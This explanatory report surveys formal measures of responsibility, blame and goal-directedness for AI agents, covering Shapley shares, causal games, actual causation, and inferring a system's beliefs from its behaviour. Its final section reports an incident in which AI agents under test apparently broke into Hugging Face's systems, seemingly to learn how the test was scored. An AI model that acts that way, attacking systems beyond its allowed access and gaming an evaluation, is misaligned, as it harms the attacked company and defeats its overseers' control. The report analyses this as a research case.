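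Suppose Mr B beats Mr G in an election by 11 votes to 0. Five voters would have to switch before any remaining supporter's vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If Mr B wins by 6 to 5, each of his six supporters is already decisive and has a degree of 1, while Mr G's supporters have a degree of 0. If all 100 fishermen overfish, 90 others would have to stop before one man's restraint could save the fish, so each man's degree is 1/91.

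These degrees are not shares of a fixed total, since they add up to 11/6 in the first election and to 6 in the second. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and they point out that the only voter in an election has the same degree as each voter on the winning side of a 100–99 vote.

They also want to account for the size of each person's contribution. In their example, a porch that can hold 999 pounds collapses after one person leaves 900 pounds of garbage on it and another leaves 100. They give both people a degree of 1/2 and propose dividing an action's weight by the combined weight of the action and the other changes needed. But removing either load would have saved the porch, so no other changes are needed, and both people have a degree of 1 with or without the weights. The weights help only if either load would have been enough to collapse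 the porch by itself. If the porch could bear only 50 pounds, the degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility, calculated with the agent's probabilities from before it acted. For the recommender, this is 0.7, because the polarising post has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the polarisation of users with E from 2 to 8, and 0 for other users. This equals the recommender's degree of blameworthiness without costs, but the two measures differ when there are several agents. If two assassins each know that the other will shoot, and one bullet is enough to kill the victim, each has a degree of blameworthiness of 0 but a degree of blame of 1/2.

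In another example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The man with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each man's degree of blame is 1/10. If all ten have live bullets and know it, nine others would have to hold fire before one man's shot became decisive, so each man's degree of blame is again 1/10. The measure therefore assigns the same blame to someone who probably fired a blank and someone who knowingly fired a fatal shot alongside nine others, which seems wrong.

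The law can hold one person liable for all of the damage even when several people caused it. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which suggests that each should pay $50. But under the American rule of joint and several liability, the owner can recover the whole $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. Friedenberg and Halpern reply that legal penalties depend on more than blame, and that degrees of blame may still matter when Suzy asks Billy to repay part of the money.

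### Blaming the group first

Friedenberg and Halpern start with the group's blame and then divide it among the members. They compare what happened with what the group could have brought about by coordinating. The group's degree of blameworthiness, relative to one way of coordinating, is

δ × (N − max(0, c′ − c)) / N.

Here δ is how much coordination would have lowered the probability of the outcome. The cost c′ includes the effort of coordinating and the expected cost of what the members would then do, while c is the cost of what they actually did. As before, N sets how much costs matter. The group's overall degree is the largest result across all feasible ways of coordinating.

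Suppose the fishermen could have agreed on a system of fines that cut the probability of the fish dying from 1 to 0.1, at an extra cost of 20. With N = 100, their degree of blameworthiness is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If no two of them spoke the same language, the cost might have been 95, and the degree would be 0.045. The degree depends on whether they could have set up the fines and at what cost, not on whether they would have wanted to.

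Each alternative is a probability distribution over what might happen, because coordination seldom works perfectly. Even with sensors on every boat, some fishermen might overfish. Friedenberg and Halpern could model how the fishermen might lobby politicians or install the sensors, but they think such a model may be too difficult to build. They therefore assign a cost directly to each distribution. This keeps the formula simple, but people who disagree about how easily the fishermen could have cooperated will have to settle that before using it.

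### Dividing the group's blame

Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's total blameworthiness among its members using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. A member's share is the amount by which their joining raises the group's degree of blameworthiness, averaged over all possible orders in which the members could join one at a time.

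H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that this is the only method with the following properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole group's blame.
- Symmetry: renaming the members does not change their shares.
- Strong monotonicity: a member who adds at least as much to every group's blame in one situation as in another gets at least as large a share in it.

Suppose two platforms each show a user a polarising post, and either post is enough to polarise her. Neither platform can prevent this alone, so each has a degree of blameworthiness of 0 on its own. Together they can prevent it, so the pair has a degree of 1 if we ignore costs. The first platform to join the group adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each platform joins first in one of the two possible orders, so averaging over both orders gives each a share of 1/2.

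If both posts were needed to polarise her, either platform could have prevented it alone. The first platform to join would add 1 and the second would add 0, but each platform's share would still be 1/2. The table below compares the measures when each platform knows what the other will do.

| Measure, for each platform | Either post is enough | Both posts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of blameworthiness | 0 | 1 |
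| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley share of the group's blame | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value solves the fishermen's problem, but it can obscure the difference between an agent who could have prevented the harm alone and one who needed help. Including the cost of coordination restores part of this difference. If coordinating costs 0.3 and N = 1, each platform's share falls to 0.35 when either post alone is enough to cause the harm. When both posts are needed, the shares stay at 1/2 because one platform can prevent the harm without coordinating.

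Friedenberg and Halpern's longer example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Five members, including voter 1, vote no, so the bill fails. Voter 1 thought that each of the other six had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, and that a group of n members could use social pressure to raise each person's chance by 5n percentage points, at a cost of 100n. Changing her own vote would have cost another 2,000.

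Given her beliefs, the best plan was for all seven to apply pressure while she still voted no. This would have cost 700 and reduced the probability of failure from 0.456 to 0.002. The group's degree of blameworthiness is 0.390, which is consistent with N = 5,000, since 0.453 × 4,300/5,000 = 0.390.

| Voter | Difference from voter 1 | Group's blame | Her own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
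| 2 | Changing her vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | Pressure adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | Pressure costs 150n | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | The others start at 40 per cent | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | She votes yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Voter 6 gets some blame even though she voted for the bill, because she could have pressured the others. Voter 3 believes such pressure is less effective than voter 1 believes it is. This lowers the group's blame but slightly raises voter 3's own share, because her vote matters more if the group can do less by persuasion.

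Each row uses a different voter's beliefs and costs, so the shares in the last column cannot meaningfully be added together. To divide the committee's blame among its members, an evaluator would have to choose one set of beliefs and costs. Friedenberg and Halpern allow the evaluator to use one member's view or society's view of what is reasonable, but they admit that it is unclear what a group's own beliefs would be.

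Some philosophers doubt that a group's blame can always be divided. In 1968, David Cooper compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and not from a fixed contribution by each. Friedenberg and Halpern think he would reject the efficiency condition. Their measure of group blame does not depend on the Shapley value, so someone who agreed with Cooper could still use it.

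### Costs and blame in a causal game

Hammond and colleagues suggest using causal games, in which each agent has its own utility, to assess costs, blame and intention from each agent's standpoint. These games can also help explain why coordination is costly.

Suppose the two platforms are competing for clicks, and either polarising post polarises the same eight users in ten.

| Posts | Platform 1's clicks | Platform 2's clicks | Chance that a user is polarised |
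|---|---|---|---|
| Both polarising | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Only platform 1's polarising | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Only platform 2's polarising | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Both plain | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each platform gets more clicks from the polarising post whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to show it. A platform that switched alone would lose 0.3 clicks and protect nobody, so its individual degree of blameworthiness is 0. If both switched, the chance of polarisation would fall by 0.7 and they would lose 0.2 clicks between them. With N = 1, the pair's degree of blameworthiness is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, or 0.28 each.

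But an agreement to show plain posts would not last without enforcement, because each platform could gain by breaking it. The game does not specify what enforcement would cost, but if it cost another 0.3, the pair's degree would fall to 0.35. The earlier objection to treating lost profit as an excuse also applies to the pair. If lost clicks did not count, the pair's degree would be 0.7 without enforcement costs and 0.49 with them.

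### Blame in a team that acts repeatedly

Friedenberg and Halpern allow each agent only one action. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) study teams that act over many steps and share a reward. The amount to be divided is the team's shortfall, the difference between the best expected reward it could have achieved and the expected reward of its actual policies. They also calculate how much each smaller group could have improved the reward if everyone else had kept their policies. Their measures do not include the agents' beliefs or the difficulty of coordinating.

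They would like a method of dividing blame to have four properties:

- Efficiency: it distributes the whole shortfall.
- Symmetry: agents who could contribute equally to every group's improvement get equal blame.
- Invariance: an agent whose change of policy would never help any group gets no blame.
- Performance monotonicity: if the other agents' policies stay the same, an agent does not get more blame for adopting a policy that gives the team an equal or higher reward.

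Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can have all four properties. For example, two robots can earn 10 by lifting a crate together, but neither can lift it alone, and robot 2 stays idle. If robot 1 waits at the crate, only robot 2 needs to change, so invariance and efficiency assign the whole shortfall of 10 to robot 2. If robot 1 is idle too, neither robot can improve the reward alone, so symmetry and efficiency assign 5 to each. But with robot 2 idle, the team earns 0 whether or not robot 1 waits. Performance monotonicity therefore requires robot 1's blame to be the same in both cases, which contradicts the 0 it gets in the first case and the 5 it gets in the second.

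Performance monotonicity is the least convincing of the four here, because robot 1 was ready to help in one case and not in the other. But giving it up can discourage useful behaviour. Suppose robot 1 can also carry a small box alone, for a reward of 2. If its partner is idle, carrying the small box is the best it can do.

| Robot 1's choice | Team reward | Shortfall | Shapley blame (robot 1, robot 2) | Marginal contribution | Average participation |
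|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits at the crate | 0 | 10 | 1, 9 | 2, 10 | 2.33, 5 |
| Carries the box | 2 | 8 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 1.33, 1.33 |

Under the Shapley value, robot 1's blame rises from 1 to 4 when it takes the more useful action, because robot 2 could no longer fix the problem just by helping at the crate. Marginal contribution assigns each robot blame for what it could have improved alone. This avoids penalising robot 1, but it assigns 12 units of blame for a shortfall of 10 in the first row and no blame in the second.

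Average participation is Triantafyllou and colleagues' compromise. For every possible group, it takes the improvement the group could have made and divides it equally among the group's pivotal members, who are those who could add something to at least one group. It then averages these shares over all the groups. It never distributes more than the shortfall, but often much less. It also satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which applies only when the same agents remain pivotal.

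The researchers tested for this problem in a grid world where one agent chose moves and another could override them for a penalty. The overriding agent planned using a model of its partner, and the researchers varied that model's accuracy. Under marginal contribution and average participation, the overriding agent received the least blame when its model was correct. Under the Shapley value it did not, so an agent trying to avoid blame would have had reason to plan with a wrong model.

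In another test, four agents failed to meet a target that required at least m of them to change their actions. The Shapley value always distributed the whole shortfall as blame, while average participation distributed less as m increased. For a shortfall of 1, the definition of average participation implies total blame of 1, 0.73, 0.33 and 0.07 for m from 1 to 4. When all four had to change, the agents together received almost no blame, which is close to the fishermen's problem. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every purpose.

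### Which actions caused a particular failure

The team's shortfall is an average over everything that might happen, but people often want to know who was responsible for a particular failure. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study this question for teams whose members each have only partial information. They turn the decision process into a structural causal model by moving all the randomness into background variables. As with the recommender, more than one such model fits the same probabilities, so the researchers have to choose one.

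Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that definitions of causation should consider what each agent knew when it acted. In one example, an assassin can poison a victim's water at two moments. His policy is to poison it at the second moment unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first moment, and the victim dies. To save the victim, we would have to prevent the first poisoning and stop him from poisoning the water later. A version of the but-for test that allows combined causes therefore counts his failure to poison the water the second time as part of the cause of death. They reject this, because he held back only because he had already poisoned the water.

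In another example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the victim's water or his wine. An assassin watches him, then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, we can hold fixed that the assassin poisoned the wine. Putting the antidote in the wine would then have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause. But the bodyguard could not have saved the victim, because if he had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water.

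Their own definition starts with a smallest set of actions that would have to change for the outcome to change. An action in this set is part of the cause if the agent would still have had the same information in the imagined course of events. Otherwise, it is one of the background changes needed to test the cause. Under this definition, the first poisoning caused the death in the water example, but the bodyguard's choice did not cause the death in the other example.

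Triantafyllou and colleagues also change how Chockler and Halpern's measure applies to agents who act more than once. The assassin with the water would have poisoned it later if he had not done so the first time. Two of his actions would therefore have to change, and a direct extension of the measure gives him a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If he had been willing to try only once, it would be 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues stop counting an agent's own background changes, so the degree is 1 in both cases. This seems right, since a backup plan for murder should not reduce his responsibility. They also take a weighted average over all the causes of the outcome, instead of using only the cause that gives the agent the highest degree. A cause in which the agent took no part counts as zero, so the average reflects how many of the causes involved that agent.

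They compared the definitions on a card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes. Even one short game that ended 0–0 had 19 sets of changes that would have let the agents' team win. In longer games, where the two agents took 12 actions in total, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition usually included at least 2 actions that the agent had taken on information it would not have had in the imagined game. The but-for version usually included at least 3 such actions. Correcting the definitions changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, with the largest total change ranging from 50 to 112 per cent depending on the method.

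These changes are the largest in any of the sampled games and are not typical. The experiment shows that the choice of definition can matter a great deal, but it did not test which definition people would accept. The researchers also knew the agents' policies and the chance events in full, and found the causes by searching through the alternatives.

### Effects that pass through other agents

An agent can also contribute to an outcome by changing what others do. Suppose a second platform responds to a polarising post on the first platform by showing the same user a follow-up. Of ten users, one becomes polarised after a plain post with no follow-up, three after a plain post with the follow-up, four after the polarising post alone, and eight after both.

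The polarising post therefore polarises seven more users in ten than the plain post would. If we change the first post but have the second platform behave as though it had stayed plain, the increase is three. If we leave the first post plain but have the second platform behave as though it had been polarising, the increase is two. The remaining two users are polarised only when both changes are made. These calculations use nested counterfactuals, now with another agent's response in place of the user's opinion.

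*Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) introduces a measure of an action's effect through a chosen set of agents in a sequential decision process. It also gives conditions under which researchers can identify this effect and an algorithm for estimating it. In the experiments, the algorithm worked in a setting where the theoretical assumptions did not hold. The paper leaves to future work a formula for dividing an action's total effect among the agents and the later states of the environment.

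Even a complete division of the effect would not settle who is to blame. The first platform's effect includes the two users in ten whom the follow-up alone would polarise, but the second platform chose to show them the follow-up. If the first platform could have foreseen this, it seems fair to blame both platforms. Blaming one doesn't have to reduce the blame on the other unless the shares must add up to a fixed total.

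### When the agents' policies are uncertain

An evaluator may have to infer the agents' policies from incomplete records. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that no agent should receive more blame because of this uncertainty than it would if its policy were known. They name this condition after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. An evaluator can satisfy the condition by calculating each agent's blame under every plausible set of policies and using the lowest figure.

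In the simulations, using a single best estimate of the policies typically gave some agents too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The cautious method never gave an agent too much blame, but it distributed less blame in total as the uncertainty grew. Average participation stayed closest to the results it would have given with full information. The Shapley value distributed more blame but was less reliable.

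Suppose the records do not show whether robot 1 was waiting at the crate or carrying the box. Its Shapley blame is either 1 or 4, so the cautious figure is 1. Robot 2's is either 9 or 4, so the cautious figure is 4. Together they get 5 units of blame, although the team fell short by at least 8.

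## What can be known about a real AI system's beliefs, goals and alternatives

The definitions of intention and blame depend on an agent's beliefs and goals, and several also depend on what would have happened if it had acted differently. In the recommender example, the modeller specifies all of this. For a real AI system, someone has to find it out, usually by watching what the system does. But an evaluator with complete records of what the two robots did would still not know what either had expected of its partner.

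### Recovering a causal model from behaviour

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it does nearly as well as possible under a wide enough range of changes to that environment. An observer who knows the agent's utility function can reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. The reconstruction is exact if the agent always chooses optimally. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the reconstruction has small errors and may miss some weak causal links.

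The argument relies on finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a separate program predicts whether a user is polarised, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its prediction has no effect on the user. If everyone sees the polarising post, 80 per cent of users become polarised, so the program predicts "polarised". Now suppose that only a proportion q of users see the post, and someone makes sure that the rest are unpolarised. The program is given q but not told which group a user belongs to. The chance that a user is polarised is now 0.8q, which falls below 0.5 when q falls below 0.625, so the program changes its prediction at that point. An observer who didn't know the 80 per cent figure could vary q, find the switch at 0.625, and calculate 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

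The same method works for the plain post. The program guesses "unpolarised" when everyone sees this post, so the observer mixes in users whom someone has polarised. The program now switches its guess at a q of about 0.556, which implies that the plain post polarises 10 per cent of users. The two percentages differ, so the observer also learns that posts affect opinions. Richens and Everitt extend this procedure to larger graphs, working backwards from the variables that directly affect the utility.

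The theorem holds only under the strong assumption that the agent can cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it cannot see. Richens and Everitt compare such an agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment. To make good decisions there without retraining, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. The theorem also excludes a few finely balanced environments and any task in which the same decision is best in every environment.

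It also doesn't cover decisions that affect the environment, such as the recommender's choice of post. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, extends the result to such decisions ("even under mediation").

The reconstructed model is also hard to use for judging blame, because blame often depends on beliefs that were wrong. The model describes the real environment, and we can infer the agent's beliefs from it only because the agent performs so well. The drunk driver who thought an accident unlikely was not choosing well under changed conditions, so the theorem would guarantee little about what he believed.

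### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. Their agent can pursue goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The observer offers it a choice between two incompatible goals, and its choice gives information about which one it is more likely to achieve. From enough of these choices, the observer can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

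√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 for goals of 11 steps and 0.06 for goals of 101 steps. This limit is less informative for rare events. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the limit at 101 steps is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. A very capable agent could therefore have learned almost nothing about a rare accident. This is a problem for assigning blame, since many serious harms are rare.

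The result does not extend to agents that optimise only for the immediate outcome. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities. Similarly, in case A the recommender would show the polarising post whether that post swayed 40 per cent of users or 80 per cent, so we cannot infer from its choice which figure it expects.

The researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five possible actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. The proof requires the agent to observe its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to relax that requirement.

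Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows it in any deeper sense. They also describe a version that recovers the agent's own model, accurate or not, by assuming that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. This version is closer to what a theory of blame needs, but an evaluator would have to justify the assumption, and an agent that acts carelessly on its beliefs would violate it.

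### What ordinary records leave open

An investigator usually has records of what a system did in the conditions it encountered, but not of how it would respond to every possible change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* examines how much an observer can infer from such records if the system knows the effects of its decisions in its original environment.

In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Patients' outcomes also depend on their blood pressure, which is normal in 40 per cent of them. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients, and treatment 0 works for half of them. Doctors then give everyone a second drug that makes their blood pressure normal. The records don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond with normal blood pressure, so treatment 1 could now work for 40 to 100 per cent of all patients, and treatment 0 for 20 to 80 per cent. The system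 might believe that either treatment is better, and its past behaviour is consistent with both possibilities.

The range is narrower when the records cover more environments, and also when the new condition was already common in them. But if the system learns only that something has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision. This is consistent with Richens and Everitt, because their observer sees what the agent does under every relevant change. After an accident, an evaluator who has only the system's logs is closer to the position of the observer in the medical example.

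We can learn even less from behaviour about whether a system believes its decisions are fair. Suppose we want to know how much better or worse the system thinks a decision would have turned out if the person had belonged to another group. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the answers consistent with the system's behaviour always span a range of 1 that includes zero. Records of behaviour therefore can never show that a system believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are close to fair.

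These results also assume that the observer knows the system's goal. If the system has learned to pursue something else, and the observer knows nothing about how that goal relates to the measured one, they cannot use the records to rule out any preferences the system might have in new conditions. If they know something about how the two goals are related, they can rule out some preferences, but fewer than if they knew the system's goal.

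### Whether a system is pursuing a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. It measures a system's goal-directedness by how much better we can predict its decisions if we suppose that it has a particular goal than if we suppose that it acts at random.

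A system can pursue a goal without being good at it, so they consider every level of success it might have. For each level, they find the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. They then use whichever of these policies, π\*, best predicts the system's actual decisions. For a single decision D with k options, the system's goal-directedness is

max over π\* of E[log π\*(D | observations) − log(1/k)].

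Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is on its left or its right, and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives an 80 per cent chance of running towards the cheese, and its average log probability is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always ran towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score with two options. A mouse that always ran away from it would get the same score, because avoiding the cheese counts as equally good evidence of a goal.

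By this measure, a recommender that always shows the polarising post scores 0.69 for pursuing clicks and 0.69 for pursuing polarisation, because both goals predict its behaviour equally well. The scores differ if the recommender can see which users are steadfast. Neither post would polarise those users, so the goal of polarising people does not predict which post they will see. Steadfast users make up a fifth of all users, so the score for polarisation falls to 0.8 × 0.69 = 0.55, while the score for clicks stays at 0.69. Each score is the same in case A as in case B, so we cannot use the measure to determine whether polarisation is a means or a side effect.

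Scores also depend on the task and the researcher's choice of variables. In a small grid world, optimal agents scored lower when the goal was easier to reach, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to succeed. Any system without randomness can get the highest score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative. Computing the measure also requires running different policies in the environment, so records of past behavior are not enough.

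*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that is easier to compute, based on whether a system's policy is close to optimal for many reward functions that each reward only a few situations. Xu and Rivera tested it in toy environments.

### Whether a language model uses its abilities

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

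(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance).

For example, suppose a model has to choose two blocks that make the tallest tower. A random pair gives a tower of 15 centimetres on average. The model's towers average 16, and would average 17 if it made full use of its abilities. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5. A model that measured blocks badly could still score 1 if it made full use of the ability it had.

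The researchers used four tasks with simulated blocks:

- Measure the blocks with an imprecise instrument and build the tallest two-block tower.
- Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- Build those two towers, despite occasional random actions and irrelevant text.
- Do all of this without being told the heights.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested how fully eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic used their abilities to pursue a given goal. The tests, run in March and April 2025, measured each model separately on the skills involved, such as estimating a block's height, and used simulations to work out how well it could have done on the whole task. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. They often estimated heights well when that was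 the only task, but took too few measurements when it was part of a larger one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little.

These models are now old, and the study left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies. Its distinction is still useful for blame. The doctor who was too lazy to read the warning about a drug could have read it, unlike a doctor who never received it. A similar test could help show whether a safer alternative was within a system's abilities. But such a test measures how hard a model works towards a goal the researchers have set, and doesn't reveal any other goals the model may have.

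*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model. In the tests, the agent coped well with changes that left a task equally difficult and with tasks that required intermediate goals, but harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The researchers then examined the model's internal activations for information about the goal, before and after it reasoned about what to do. Such internal evidence could help when two goals predict the same behaviour, as clicks and polarisation do for the recommender.

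### What would have happened otherwise

Someone who knew the recommender's beliefs and goals perfectly might still not know whether its post made the difference to a particular user. They might not know how likely it is that a user who became polarised after seeing that post would have stayed unpolarised with the plain post.

Experiments that show each post to a random group cannot give a single answer. As the rival model with the contrarian user showed, they establish only that between 70 and 80 per cent of users would become polarised if shown the polarising post but not if shown the plain one. Since 80 per cent of users become polarised when shown the polarising post, the probability that one of them would not have become polarised with the plain post is between 70/80 = 0.875 and 1.

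In general, if the polarising post polarises a proportion p₁ of users and the plain post polarises p₀, the probability lies between

max(0, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁) and min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁).

| Polarised by the polarising post | Polarised by the plain post | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.875 | 1 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

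A larger experiment of the same kind would not narrow these ranges, but an assumption could. The lowest figure is correct if there are no contrarians, meaning people who would be polarised by the plain post but not by the polarising one.

More detailed information about the users could also help. Suppose their reading histories identify those with E = 9 or E = 10, whom the polarising post never polarises. An experiment on the remaining users would show that the polarising post polarises all of them. The answer would be exactly 7/8 if the plain post polarised one in eight of these users, and 1 if it polarised none.

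This uncertainty does not affect the recommender's degree of blameworthiness under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Under Beckers's definition, however, the probability that the recommender is responsible for this user's polarisation could be anywhere from 0.875 to 1 in the simple graph.

The system's own beliefs about harm can be known only within similar limits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* derives these limits by extending bounds on the probability of causation that Pearl published in 1999 and developed with Jin Tian in 2000. If the recommender knows how often each post polarises users, the harm it expects from the polarising post, compared with the plain one, must be between 0.7 and 0.8. Even the causal model that Richens and Everitt recover would not narrow this range, because it contains the effects of interventions but not counterfactuals about individual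 cases.

Engineers can establish what the recommender would have chosen under different conditions more easily than what a user would have done. If they have saved the program's complete state, including its random numbers, they can run it again with one input changed, but they cannot do the same with a user.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded in its technical report of August 2026 that its agents probably carried out the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the same month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, and that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring worked. These findings are evidence of who took part and what their goal was. Applying the definitions of intention and blame to this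 event is this report's own analysis. Calculating each agent's blame would also require the probability it gave to causing harm and an estimate of what would have happened if it had held back. If the attack would have succeeded without any one of the 700, and each agent expected this, then each agent's degree of blameworthiness could be close to zero, like each fisherman's, even if the group's was high. The number of participants isn't enough to establish whether this was the case, although rerunning the agents in a sealed copy of the test might help. OpenAI's own blame depends on how likely the company should have thought such an attack was before it started the test, which can't be established from the agents' behaviour alone.
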